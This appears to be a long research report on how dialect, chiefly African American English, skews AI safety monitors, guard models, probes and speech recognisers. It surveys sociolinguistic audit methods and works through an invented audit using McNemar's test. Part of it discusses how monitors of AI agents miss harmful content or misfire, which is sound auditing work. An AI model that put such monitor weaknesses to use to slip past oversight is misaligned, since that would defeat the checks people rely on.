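The two kinds of monitor also overlap. An agent's record usually includes the user's instructions, and the agent may quote the user or reply in the same dialect. If a monitor scores the whole record, a user's AAE could raise the score of an agent that did nothing wrong. The dialect evidence would then apply directly, and the user's work would stop.

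Kramár and colleagues tested only what users send to Gemini, and describe probes for the model's output as future work. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) did examine output in *AFRIGUARD*, which tested how language models respond to harmful and harmless prompts in ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Weaker models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their replies were garbled or incomplete. An evaluator that counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal would overestimate how safe such a model is, especially in the languages the model handles worst.

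The researchers also trained a small classifier to recognise refusals in these languages. It scored over 90% on F1, a measure that combines the share of its alerts that are correct with the share of refusals it finds. An existing multilingual classifier scored below 70%, but it had no training in African languages and could process only short texts, so the comparison does not show how much of its lower score was due to language.

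### Do general language models make better monitors?

One reply is that probes and small guards are fragile, so developers can use a large general language model as the monitor instead. Such a model has learned from a wide range of text, including some dialect, so it should recognise a harmful request however the user phrases it. Kramár and colleagues make a similar assumption when they pass uncertain cases to a language model.

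Some evidence supports the reply. *False Sense of Security* reports that three language models, when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, even on the collections where the probes failed. These tests were easy, though, because they contrasted plainly harmful prompts with everyday instructions. The paper does not report how the language models did on the harmless prompts with alarming words, which would have been the more useful comparison.

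Gemini 2.5 Flash missed far fewer harmful conversations than the selected probe, but it flagged twice as many harmless security questions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55% of the harmful requests in very long prompts, so using a language model as the monitor did not guarantee reliable detection.

*AFRIGUARD*, published in October 2026, offers a harder test. It has both harmless and harmful prompts for each of about 250 everyday scenarios per language, so a monitor cannot succeed by recognising the topic. Native speakers checked the labels. Azime and colleagues compared specialised guard models with general ones in English and in the African languages.

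Nearly half of the guards scored an F1 of 53% or less in the African languages, about what guessing would give on a balanced test. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harmful prompts, while the other guards erred mostly by flagging harmless ones. Commercial general models did much better and made fewer errors of both kinds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was a partial exception, scoring about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English.

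The reply is therefore right about many existing guards, but the advantage of general models may come mostly from the languages in their training data. The best open model, which averaged 90.6%, was one its developers had adapted to African languages. The researchers also trained a guard with only 270 million parameters, very small by current standards, on African-language examples, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. A small monitor trained on suitable data may be a better choice than a large one that wasn't.

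These tests measure whether a model understands a request, but a model can know exactly what an AAE speaker means and still judge the speaker unfairly. General models judged dialect writers by stereotype in the German study, and they wrongly detected anger more often in AAE-dense tweets. *AFRIGUARD* compares languages, so it can't show whether a monitor would treat two varieties of English equally.

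An operator could add a rule telling the monitor to ignore dialect, but it may not work. Kondapally and colleagues found that instructions to rate both varieties fairly helped only in some cases, and in the German study, naming the dialect in the prompt often increased bias. An operator would have to test such a rule before relying on it.

Using a language model only for uncertain cases leaves another gap. For example, a probe might pass a case to the language model when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and decide the rest itself. The harmless message from the earlier example has a p of 0.31 in the standard variety, so the language model checks it. A dialect shift of 1.2 raises p to 0.60, which is still within that range. A stronger shift of 2.4 raises p to 0.83, so the probe flags the message without a second check, although the language model might have recognised it as harmless.

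The language model corrects the probe's moderate errors but never receives the largest ones, including harmful messages whose dialect lowers their scores below 0.2. Developers could find these errors by also sending the language model a random sample of the cases that the probe decided alone, with extra samples from dialects that are rare in the traffic. A probe uses so little compute that even a small sample would noticeably increase the total, but without one developers cannot tell how often the probe is confidently wrong.

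## Methods from sociolinguistics for testing a monitor

To find out whether a monitor treats a dialect differently, an auditor needs either two versions of a message that differ only in dialect, or ordinary speech in which someone has marked the dialect features. Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between people and situations, have produced both kinds of material since the 1960s. They designed their methods to study human speakers and listeners, so some parts are hard to apply to software.

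### One speaker, two varieties

The matched-guise method began in Canada to measure what people think of French and English speakers. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* quotes the original procedure, which Lambert and colleagues published in 1960. They translated a French passage of two and a half minutes into English, and four bilingual men each recorded both versions. Two other men recorded one version each, as practice and filler. Listeners heard the ten recordings in alternating languages and rated each speaker, without knowing that some voices came up twice. The researchers analysed only the ratings given to the four bilingual men.

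In a matched-guise test, listeners rate recordings of one person giving the same message in two language varieties. Because the voice and the message stay the same, a difference between the ratings should come from the language. An auditor can replace the listeners with a monitor. Suppose someone who speaks both African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) records the same 50 harmless messages in each variety with the same microphone. If the monitor flags nine of the AAE recordings and three of the SAE recordings, neither the speaker's voice nor the equipment explains the gap.

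The recordings are the method's weak point because few people speak both varieties equally well, and a speaker who performs a dialect for a test may exaggerate it. If both versions use the same words, the test covers only accent. Using AAE grammar in the AAE version covers more of the dialect, but someone has to write that script, and any mistakes in it affect the result. The method also can't show how often real callers talk like the recordings.

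Lambert and colleagues did not tell their listeners that they would hear the same speakers more than once, and most later researchers did the same. Soukup doubts that this is necessary. In a trial run in Oman, a man listened to his own aunt speaking Arabic and Baluchi, a minority language there. He recognised her, yet he rated her as much less educated and slightly more likeable when she spoke Baluchi. Soukup therefore proposes an "open guise" test, in which listeners know they are comparing two ways of speaking used by the same person.

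An auditor doesn't need to hide the comparison from a monitor that scores one message at a time, because the monitor has no memory of the previous message. But a language model that receives both versions in one prompt is in much the same position as Soukup's listeners, and Kondapally and colleagues found that gaps mostly widened in that arrangement. An auditor should present messages the way the product does, one at a time for a call monitor and together for a tool that ranks applicants.

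Critics of matched guise also object that it treats each social group as having one variety, when many people switch between varieties in a single conversation. Some researchers have responded by recording speakers as they switch. In one experiment that Soukup describes, French Canadians rated a speaker who switched between European and Canadian French. A monitor audit could likewise include messages that begin in SAE and end in AAE. These matter most for a monitor that scores a message by its highest-scoring stretch of text, since a single sentence in dialect could be enough to trigger it.

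### Telephone audits

Listeners' ratings may not predict what they do, so audit studies measure their decisions directly. In the University of Michigan's *It's Good to Hear Your Voice*, the linguist Kelly Wright describes collecting 90 Craigslist advertisements for rental properties in three neighbourhoods of Knoxville, Tennessee, and phoning the numbers. A single caller, fluent in all three dialects, asked the property managers about the properties in AAE, mainstream US English or Southern English. The main outcome was whether the caller got an appointment to view the property.

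The two non-standard dialects did significantly better in neighbourhoods whose residents matched the group people associate with the dialect, as AAE did in a neighbourhood associated with Black residents. Other listeners who rated the caller's voices formed three very different impressions of the same person, even though they did not reliably identify the speaker's race.

The equivalent for a monitor is to send test messages to the working system and record whether it blocks or escalates them. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) used a similar approach to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They only had to type questions and needed no access to the model. Rufus gave poorer answers to questions in several less prestigious dialects of English, and typing errors widened the gap.

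The Knoxville results are a reason not to generalise from one customer's installation of a monitor to another. The caller's dialects got different results in different parts of the city because different people answered the phone. A monitor's scores don't change between school districts, but the thresholds and the staff who review alerts do.

An audit of the whole system doesn't reveal which part went wrong. If a school calls in more AAE speakers than SAE speakers after equivalent messages, the cause could be the classifier or the staff member who read the alert. Outsiders often can't run the test because they can't see the result. For example, a prisoner's relative never learns that software has flagged a call. To measure misses, the auditor would have to send messages that sound like real threats, which could lead to a police visit unless the operator knows about the test.

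### Matched guise in writing

Matched guise tests of language models use written text instead of voices. Hofmann and colleagues, and later Kondapally and colleagues, used the same collection of AAE tweets paired with SAE versions written by crowdworkers. Harvey and colleagues argue that this collection is unsuitable for matched guise tests because the two versions differ in more than dialect.

Some of the differences come from the instructions. The researchers asked the crowdworkers to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons, all of which make a text more formal in any variety. They also asked the crowdworkers to keep swear words, apart from the n-word, but the workers often removed them. In more than 10% of the pairs, the AAE tweet contained a larger number of common swear words than its SAE version. One angry tweet about men became "Men are not the best at having a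 high pain tolerance", followed by a polite question.

This is a serious fault in a test of a toxicity monitor. Swearing can legitimately raise a toxicity score, so a monitor with no prejudice against AAE would still score the original tweets higher. Swearing probably also explains part of the gap that Kondapally and colleagues found on traits such as rudeness and articulateness, but it is a less convincing explanation of their gaps on determination or intelligence.

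Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing AAE tweets with ordinary tweets by other people, which are about as informal. That solves the problem of formality but gives up the matched meaning, so a difference in scores could come from the topics people tweet about. An auditor could instead write each message three times:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Formal SAE | She is very angry with me. |
| Casual SAE | she's so mad at me lol |
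| Casual AAE | she so mad at me lol |

The difference between the two SAE versions measures the effect of informality, and the difference between the two casual versions measures the effect of the null copula. Kim and colleagues' control with typing errors tests whether a filter reacts to any unusual text, but not whether it reacts to informality.

People rather than language models should check that the casual versions are equally casual. In *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a human panel judged 25 of 40 pairs of chatbot replies equally formal. Of the same 40 pairs, one language model judged only three equally formal and another judged none. When the panel chose one reply as more formal, the models mostly agreed, but they also found differences where people saw none. An auditor who relied on them might therefore throw away well-matched pairs.

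Software also makes it easy to test many guises at once. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) uses complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Two OpenAI models rewrote each complaint in 36 ways, one for each combination of age, type of place, education and social status, with an instruction to keep every fact. A system that decides complaints should reach the same decision on all 36 versions.

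Thirty-six guises make 630 pairs to compare, and at the usual 5% significance level about 31 of those comparisons would look significant even if the system treated everyone alike. The researchers therefore explored the results on 2,000 complaints, then fixed their analysis and ran it once on 1,000 new ones. Auditors of a monitor rarely have a reason to skip this confirmation on new data.

The rewrites are harder to trust. A model asked to write like a poor rural person who left education after high school will write what it has learned to expect of such a person, which may be a stereotype. If another model treats the rewrite badly, this shows that the two models share a stereotype, but not that real complainants would be treated badly. Each OpenAI model also judged only its own rewrites, so a difference between the two models could come from their writing or their judging.

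### Counting where a feature could have occurred

Variationist analysis, which the linguist William Labov developed in the 1960s, works on ordinary speech, so it doesn't need the specially made messages that matched guise does. It starts from the fact that people vary how they speak. An AAE speaker may say "she happy" in one sentence and "she's happy" in the next, and the analyst tries to explain what makes each form more likely.

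Labov's *The Isolation of Contextual Styles* sets out three steps for measuring how a sound varies, using New Yorkers' pronunciation of "r" as one example. The analyst lists all the places where the sound could vary, defines the possible variants, and calculates an index, here the percentage of those places where the speaker pronounced the "r". Most of the judgement is in the first step. Labov included words like "beard" and "car" but left out "bird" and "her", whose vowel has a separate history. He also left out a final "r" before a vowel, as in "four o'clock", because New Yorkers pronounce it much more often there. Including these cases would have blurred the pattern.

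Labov's principle of accountability requires the analyst to report every place where a feature could have occurred, including those where the speaker used the standard form. Suppose two callers each leave out "is" or "are" (the null copula) 12 times. If one had 15 opportunities and the other had 60, their rates are 80% and 20%, a difference that a raw count would not show.

The null copula can occur where speakers of Standard American English could shorten "is" or "are". An analyst who also counted sentences like "I know where she is", where "is" can't be shortened, would underestimate how often people use the feature.

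The last step is to build a statistical model of which variant a speaker uses. The model estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of a variant. These include linguistic factors, such as the next sound, and social factors, such as the speaker's age and class. Sankoff and Labov's *On the uses of variable rules* traces this approach to research in South Harlem in 1968, which was the first to measure how the surrounding language affects a variable. That research examined the loss of a final "t" or "d" and the contraction and loss of "is" and "are", two of the features that now cause errors in speech recognition.

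### The monitor's error as the outcome

To audit a monitor, the analyst keeps the list of places and changes the question. Instead of asking what makes a speaker leave out the verb, the model asks what makes the monitor fail when they do. A simple version for harmless messages is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (null copula) + c × (casual tone) + d × (speaker group) + s

Here p is the probability of a false alert. Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't, and s is a separate adjustment for each speaker. If a is −3, a formal SAE-style message has a false alert probability of 4.7%. If b is 0.7, leaving out the verb doubles the odds, and the probability rises to 9.1%. A large d would mean that something about the group's messages other than these features, such as vocabulary, also affects the monitor.

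Adjusting for speakers matters because one person's messages resemble one another. Without the adjustment, 5,000 messages from ten people would count as 5,000 independent observations, and the results would seem far more certain than they are.

The principle of accountability guards against an easy mistake here. Suppose an auditor reads 100 false alerts, all on messages that had a place for "is" or "are", and finds that 60 contain a null copula. That would fit either of these invented monitors:

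| | Harmless messages | False alerts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitor A** | | | |
| Null copula | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Verb present | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| **Monitor B** | | | |
| Null copula | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Verb present | 800 | 40 | 5% |

Leaving out the verb does not affect whether Monitor A flags a message, but its users often leave it out. Monitor B is six times as likely to flag a harmless message if the verb is missing. To tell which monitor they have, an auditor needs the messages that did not raise an alert, and many organisations keep no record of those.

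Scott and colleagues adapted the method to speech recognition. Linguists had marked where each of eleven pronunciation features occurred in the recordings, and the researchers checked the recognisers' errors against those marks. They also calculated a phonetic error rate, which compares the sounds a person made with the dictionary pronunciation of the word the recogniser wrote. If someone says "caught" and the transcript has "cot", the two differ in one vowel. The calculation assumes that this vowel caused the error, but Scott and colleagues acknowledge that modern systems may not work this way.

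They examined the sound waves and listened to the recordings for a sample of 200 errors, and found that about 85% of those they had attributed to pronunciation did show the feature. This confirms that the feature was present but not that it caused the errors, for the same reason that finding 60 null copulas in 100 false alerts proves little. Mojarad and Tang's study of two features comes closer to showing cause, because it also counts the places where speakers used the standard form.

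The method is harder to adapt to a monitor than to a recogniser. A recogniser makes errors on individual words, so an auditor can match an error to a feature. A monitor gives one score to a whole message or call, which may contain dozens of features. If a ten-minute call raises an alert, the auditor needs many other calls with different mixtures of features to tell which ones contributed. Features that usually occur together, such as the null copula and habitual "be", may be impossible to separate this way. In that case the auditor needs made-up messages that contain one feature each.

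The marking is also slow, and software can do only some of it. *Answering in the User's Variety* reports false positive rates for automatic counters of AAE features, taking the worst result from 39 sets of 1,722 chatbot replies. The rate stayed below 1% for "ain't", double negatives and habitual "be", but reached 59% for the missing "-s" in sentences like "she walk" and 51% for the null copula. The researchers left the last two features out of their counts.

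The difference makes sense, because a program can search for "ain't" but has to infer that a word is missing. The null copula is also one of the features with the best evidence of causing transcription errors, so a human still has to mark it, preferably someone who knows the dialect.

### Dialect density

Dialect density reduces all this marking to one number per speaker or snippet:

density = number of dialect features / number of words

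Dialect density is the number of dialect features in a text divided by the number of words, so a ten-word sentence with one null copula and one reduced consonant cluster has a density of 0.2. An auditor can use it to compare people by how much dialect they use, instead of sorting them into two groups by race, and to check whether the monitor's errors rise steadily with use.

In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) tested how word error rate (WER) varies with dialect density, using the 150 snippets for which Koenecke and colleagues had published densities. They built four recognisers on models that had learned from large amounts of untranscribed speech. Density and WER had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.61, compared with 0.74 for the commercial systems of 2020. For the most accurate recogniser, WER rose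 by about 9.5 points for each 0.1 increase in density.

A fifth recogniser, which had no such prior learning, had a correlation of 0.46, among the lowest. But it also got 75% of the words wrong on the AAE interviews and 65% on a comparison set of white speakers. Its errors depended less on dialect partly because it was bad at recognising everyone, so the correlation with dialect density has to be read together with the overall error rate.

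The larger weakness is that density gives every feature the same weight. In the 150 snippets, pronunciation made up seven eighths of the features counted. Take two callers who each use ten features in 100 words, and suppose that every reduced cluster raises the chance of a false alert by half a point and every null copula by five points:

| | Reduced clusters | Null copulas | Density | Extra chance of a false alert |
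|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 5 points |
| Caller 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.10 | 23 points |

The second caller is affected more than four times as badly at the same density. A developer who saw only the pooled score would learn that dialect raises false alerts, but not that the null copula causes most of the increase. They might then spend the whole budget on recordings of reduced clusters.

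Pooled density is even less informative for a monitor that reads typed messages, because most pronunciation features never appear in typing. Separate rates for each feature avoid this problem and make comparisons between communities fairer, because two towns can have the same density with different mixtures of features.

A higher density of dialect features does not mean that a text is more like real dialect. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained language models to write in Australian, Indian and Northern British English, and rewarded some of them for the number of dialect features that a classifier detected. The training method that optimized most aggressively for this reward did not produce the text that human judges found most dialectal. An auditor who picks test messages by density alone could likewise miss the ones most like real dialect.

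### Recorded corpora

A corpus of natural speech contains dialect features in the mixture and at the rates that people actually use. The largest public one for AAE is CORAAL, the source of most of the recordings in the speech recognition studies. Kendall and Farrington (2023), in *CORAAL*, count more than 220 speakers in the current version. ORAAL, the University of Oregon project that publishes it, lists these parts:

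| Place | Recorded | Main speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit | 1966 | 40 |
| Washington, DC | 1968–1969 | 68 |
| Princeville, North Carolina | 2003–2004 | 16 |
| Lower East Side, New York | 2008–2009 | 10 |
| Washington, DC | 2015–2017 | 48 |
| Rochester, New York | 2016–2017 | 14 |
| Atlanta | 2017 | 13 |
| Valdosta, Georgia | 2017 and 2019 | 12 |

The corpus is stratified, meaning its builders chose speakers to fill set categories. For Washington, they aimed for at least two men and two women in each combination of four age groups and three social classes, or 48 people. An auditor can therefore test whether a monitor's errors differ by age or class, as well as between AAE and SAE. Some categories were hard to fill. Of the 68 Washington speakers from the 1960s, 38 were teenagers and only six were over 50.

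Because the transcripts keep null copulas and other AAE grammar, an auditor can also use the corpus to find which part of a speech monitor causes false alerts. The auditor runs the classifier on the human transcripts and on the recogniser's transcripts of the same audio. False alerts that appear only with the recogniser's transcripts come from transcription, and those that appear with both come from the classifier.

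The coverage is uneven. Nearly half of the speakers were interviewed in the 1960s, and more than half lived in Washington. No recordings come from west of Atlanta, so Chicago, Houston and Los Angeles are missing. The youngest Washington speakers were born in 2005 and are now about 21. A company that sells monitoring software to schools would find no speakers who are now of school age and no slang from the past seven years.

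CORAAL is also of little use for measuring how many threats a monitor misses, because almost all of its recordings are harmless. The interviewers asked about neighbourhoods, families, schools and work, and the builders cut at least one passage because it contained a graphic personal story. The recordings can still be used to measure a false positive rate. But the corpus has been public since 2018, so a developer may have trained on it, which would make the monitor look better on the test than in use.

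Sound quality complicates any comparison with white speakers, as the Princeville recordings showed. Chang and colleagues compared CORAAL with interviews of white speakers aged 18 to 25, recorded in a soundproofed booth. They matched the samples for age, gender and length, but not for sound quality. Two programs that rate audio from 1 to 5 gave CORAAL 2.3 and 3.5, and the booth recordings 3.0 and 3.7. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by staying within CORAAL and comparing sentences with and without a dialect feature, spoken by the same person on the same day.

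### Dialect text from rules

Dialect corpora have no paired versions in Standard American English (SAE), and hiring people to write them is expensive. Multi-VALUE, an open-source program, produces paired texts automatically. Its rules come from eWAVE, an online atlas in which linguists have recorded 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties of English and rated how widespread each one is.

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, show how the program changes the sentence "She is always studying". The null copula rule alone produces "She always studying", and the full set of AAE rules, which includes habitual "be", produces "She always be studying". A user can apply one rule, a chosen group, or the default set for a dialect. In the default set, each rule applies with a probability that depends on how common the feature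 is. The default settings raise the probability of uncommon features to put more strain on the system under test.

Its advantage is that an auditor can apply one dialect rule at a time. Pan and colleagues did this with three language models and thousands of multiple-choice questions. Three rules caused much of the lost accuracy: using "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a store on the corner"), dropping "is" or "are" before a noun (the null copula), and using "y'all". On questions where one of these rules could apply, applying it alone caused at least 45% of the accuracy loss seen with all of the dialect's rules. The share was 64% to 85% in AAE, Appalachian and Southern English. A developer could use a list of the most harmful rules to decide which features to add to a monitor's training data.

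These results need careful interpretation because Pan and colleagues looked mainly at questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE. Accuracy on those questions can only fall, and any rewording would change some answers. On this selection, GPT-4o-mini lost 5.0 points in AAE on a set of questions from Google users and 7.7 points on a set of exam questions. Over all the questions that the rules changed, the drops were only 1.9 and 2.3 points. An audit of a monitor should likewise count the messages that lose an alert when reworded in dialect as well as those that gain one.

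The rules also changed only 39% of the Google questions for Chicano English but almost all of them for Singaporean English. An average over every question, including the unchanged ones, would therefore make the monitor look safer for Chicano English than it is. Sometimes the conversion fails altogether, which left Painter and colleagues with 18,400 usable examples for Indian English but only 11,800 for Australian English. If long or complicated messages fail more often, the audit ends up testing the monitor on the easier ones.

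In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked linguists and other native speakers to judge text that follows the eWAVE atlas. The judges found it exaggerated and often antiquated. In one example, an earlier system that had a language model apply eWAVE rules rewrote "Do you have any tips" for an Irish speaker as "Thou have any tips". The Irish judges called "thou" archaic.

Oh and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the atlas. It covers only grammar, so the "Irish" text lacks Irish spelling and vocabulary, such as "hot press" for a linen closet. Some of its entries are also too general for a program to follow. One records that a variety has a plural form of "you" but not whether that form is "y'all" or "youse". The researchers had their judges rate the atlas's features again for each of the eight varieties they were converting American English into, leaving out features the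 atlas marks as absent from that variety. The new ratings matched the atlas for only 34% of features.

This evidence covers national varieties such as Irish and Nigerian English, but not AAE. The atlas describes spontaneous speech, while the judges had conversations with a chatbot in mind, so both could be right even where they disagree. Speakers of AAE and several other dialects checked Multi-VALUE's output, but the "thou" sentence came from a different program. Still, the AAE speakers in Mire and colleagues' study rated some rule-made text 3 out of 5 for sounding natural, so the complaint isn't confined to Ireland.

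Unnatural text can make a monitor look better or worse than it is, depending on the monitor. Exaggerated dialect could trigger false alerts that real speakers would never cause. But Pan and colleagues cite a study in which AAE text by human writers reduced models' accuracy more than text generated by rules did, perhaps because people also use words and spellings that the rules leave out. An auditor who finds no gap with Multi-VALUE therefore can't rule one out.

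Paying native speakers to rewrite messages helps, but some of the rewrites can be faulty. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) recruited people from six regions of Vietnam to rewrite 400 standard texts in dialect, and two reviewers checked each of the 2,400 results. They judged 58% fully authentic and 72% fully faithful to the original meaning, while 6.5% failed on meaning. The models' average performance fell by only 2.8% on the dialect texts, and faulty rewrites could account for a good part of a gap that size if they aren't corrected first.

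Labov argued that new data are most valuable when researchers gather them by a different method from the old data, because the two are then unlikely to share the same errors. To test a monitor, researchers can use text pairs generated by rules to identify a dialect feature that may cause errors, then check the finding with text by native speakers. If the null copula (omitting "is" or "are") leads to more false alerts in both, awkward rules or careless rewriting are unlikely to explain the result.

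### Speech under observation

Every method so far depends on samples that people produced for a researcher, and people talk differently when they know someone is studying them. Labov, in *Some principles of linguistic methodology* (1972), holds that everyone has more than one style and that people speak more formally the more attention they pay to their speech. A tape recorder alone is enough to make them more formal. Linguists most want to study the style people use when they pay least attention to their speech. Labov called this difficulty the observer's paradox, since "we have to observe how people speak when they are not being observed".

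An interview from New York shows how much one person's speech can shift. Labov's team asked people whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed. An 18-year-old student at a maritime school began his answer carefully, then described how a rope had parted and left him hanging from a masthead by his fingernails. As he got caught up in the story, he began to say "hangin'" and "nuttin'", used double negatives and reduced far more of his consonant clusters. A recogniser that handled his first sentence well might have failed on the rest, which is probably closer to how someone would sound when calling about an emergency.

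An audit based on careful speech will tend to underestimate a monitor's errors. Suppose the false positive rate is 4% for messages that include the verb "to be" and 12% for messages that leave it out (a null copula). Suppose also that speakers leave out the verb in 20% of the possible places when talking to an interviewer and in 60% at home. If each message has one such place, the overall false positive rate is 5.6% in the interview and 8.8% at home.

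| | With the verb | Null copula | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 80% of messages | 20% | 5.6% |
| Home | 40% of messages | 60% | 8.8% |

The monitor is the same in both rows. Once someone has measured how people talk at home, an auditor can correct the interview figure, but only with separate estimates of each feature's effect. The overall rate or a pooled density score is not enough.

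Linguists have ways to reduce the effect of observation on speech. They record groups of friends, who soon pay more attention to one another than to the microphone, and they employ interviewers from the community. In CORAAL, for example, the Atlanta speakers belonged to one circle of friends, and most of those in Valdosta already knew their interviewer well. Labov warns that insiders get more natural speech but from a narrower range of people, and recommends using both insiders and outsiders.

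Asking people directly about their dialect causes a related problem. Labov observed that speakers of a low-prestige dialect shift their answers irregularly, usually towards the standard. Some of the native speakers who judged the atlas for Oh and colleagues may have rated a feature as rare because they think of it as bad English and don't notice themselves using it. This could account for part of their disagreement with the atlas, although it is hard to see how it would explain "thou". The same problem applies to anyone an auditor pays to write or approve test messages in AAE.

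An auditor wants to know how people talk to the particular monitor being tested, and their most natural speech isn't always the right sample, because they may know that the monitor is listening. Chang and colleagues cite research in which older Black Americans felt pressure to change how they spoke so that a voice assistant with health information would understand them. People who phone a relative in prison hear that the call is being recorded, but may forget about it after a minute or two. Recordings from the monitor's own traffic capture whatever speakers do, as Garg and colleagues' voice searches did for Google.

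Such recordings can also hide a system's failures on AAE. If AAE speakers have learned to use standard English with a system that misunderstands AAE, its error rate in use will look nearly equal across groups, and the recordings will contain little AAE to show why. To detect this, the auditor would have to ask people whether they change how they talk to the system, or compare their calls to it with recordings of them talking among friends.

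## A dialect audit worked through with numbers

Auditing a text monitor takes little more than a set of messages and some arithmetic, but small design choices can change the result. The audit in this section is invented, as are its figures unless a source is named. The auditor wants to know whether a monitor that a company sells to schools treats AAE differently from SAE. The monitor scores what students type and has an alert threshold of 0.5.

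### Preparing the messages

For a paired test, the auditor collects 500 harmless messages by AAE speakers and asks people who know both varieties to write an equally casual SAE version of each. Many should resemble harmful messages, because a monitor will rarely flag "see you at lunch" in any dialect. She also prepares harmful messages, for use later:

| | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | we're about to kill them at the game tonight | we finna kill them at the game tonight |
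| Harmful | we're about to kill him after the game tonight | we finna kill him after the game tonight |

Native speakers then check every pair. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a Gemini model to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE and had three native AAE speakers judge 2,000 of the results. In 91.3% of cases, the three agreed on whether the translation kept the tweet's meaning. At that rate, the school auditor's checkers would disagree about roughly 44 of her 500 pairs, so she should decide beforehand whether to keep or replace them.

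The researchers also translated the SAE versions back into AAE. If a model labels both AAE versions alike but the SAE version differently, dialect is a likelier cause than a translation error. Gemma-3 gave a tweet and its SAE translation the same sentiment label in 84.9% of all pairs. Agreement was 86.6% among pairs where the model labeled both AAE versions alike and the back-translation sounded natural to the native speakers, so translation errors seem to explain little of the disagreement. However, this check can hide part of a real gap because it removes messages whose labels change easily, and those are the labels a dialect feature is most likely to change.

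The auditor should send both versions to the monitor on the same day and record which release she tested. If she tests SAE one day and AAE the next, she could mistake an update for a dialect gap. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, with 2,332 messages written by language models. Across three identical runs, the service changed its decision on 3.2% of the messages. New releases came out almost daily. On 443 messages whose requests did not change, the service flagged 90.0% of the harmful ones under one release and 97.3% under the next day's.

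### McNemar's test

The invented monitor makes these decisions on the 500 harmless pairs:

| | Flagged in SAE | Not flagged in SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in AAE | 20 | 70 |
| Not flagged in AAE | 30 | 380 |

The monitor flags 90 of the 500 messages in AAE (18%) and 50 in SAE (10%), so its false positive rate is 8 points higher in AAE. The 20 pairs flagged in both dialects add the same amount to both rates, and the 380 pairs never flagged add nothing. The gap therefore depends only on the 100 pairs where the decision changed. Of these, 70 were flagged only in AAE and 30 only in SAE, which gives (70 − 30) / 500 = 8%.

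McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce so uneven a split. If the monitor treated the varieties alike, each changed decision would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A hundred tosses give 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 is four standard deviations too many. The statistic is the square of that number. With b for the pairs flagged only in AAE and c for those flagged only in SAE,

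χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

By convention, a result is significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, which here means a statistic above 3.84. A fair monitor would produce a statistic of 16 or more in about one in 16,000 audits.

The statistic doesn't measure the size of the gap. With 50,000 pairs, a split of 5,100 to 4,700 would also give about 16, even though the gap is less than one point. The auditor should therefore report the 8-point gap with its 95% confidence interval, about 4 to 12 points.

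When few decisions change, the formula is only approximate. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with eight changed results, seven of them in one direction. The formula gives a probability of 3.4%, which is significant, but an exact calculation gives 7.0%, which is not. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 3.9%. In all 9,595 situations they examined with no real difference, mid-p raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time. The exact test was so conservative that it often missed real differences. Kim and colleagues used the exact test when fewer than 25 decisions changed, which would make a modest gap hard to confirm.

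### The harmful half

The auditor now sends the monitor 500 harmful messages in both varieties:

| | Missed in SAE | Caught in SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in AAE | 70 | 55 |
| Caught in AAE | 35 | 340 |

The miss rate is 25% in AAE and 21% in SAE. McNemar's statistic is (55 − 35)² / 90 = 4.4, which is significant at the 5% level. However, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point gap is wide, from about 0.3 to 7.7 points.

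So the monitor flags more harmless messages in AAE and also misses more harmful ones, and no change of threshold can fix both problems. If the auditor had tested only harmless messages, they might have recommended a higher threshold for AAE, which would have made the monitor miss even more threats.

Harmful pairs are difficult to write. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with over five million queries. For their paired test, they swapped the names of social groups only in neutral sentences, because they judged harmful pairs too demanding to construct. They measured misses on existing collections of hate speech instead.

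The harmful messages should also break the monitor's own rules. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in the benchmarks that *Safety-Flag* (2026) uses. Its policy covers only four kinds of harm, so some of those misses come from gaps in the policy rather than a failure to understand the message.

Who appears to be speaking also matters. Tuzhykov found that Tuteliq Detect flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of third-party reports of harm in progress. It also flagged 93.6% of the harmful messages written by Claude but 67.9% of those written by Qwen, although the Qwen sample had only 28 messages. An auditor who uses one language model to write all the harmful messages could badly underestimate the miss rate.

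### Many messages from the same speakers

To see how the monitor handles natural language, the auditor adds 1,000 harmless utterances from a corpus of transcribed interviews, 20 from each of 50 AAE speakers. The monitor flags 150 of them, or 15%. If the utterances were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.2 percentage points on either side.

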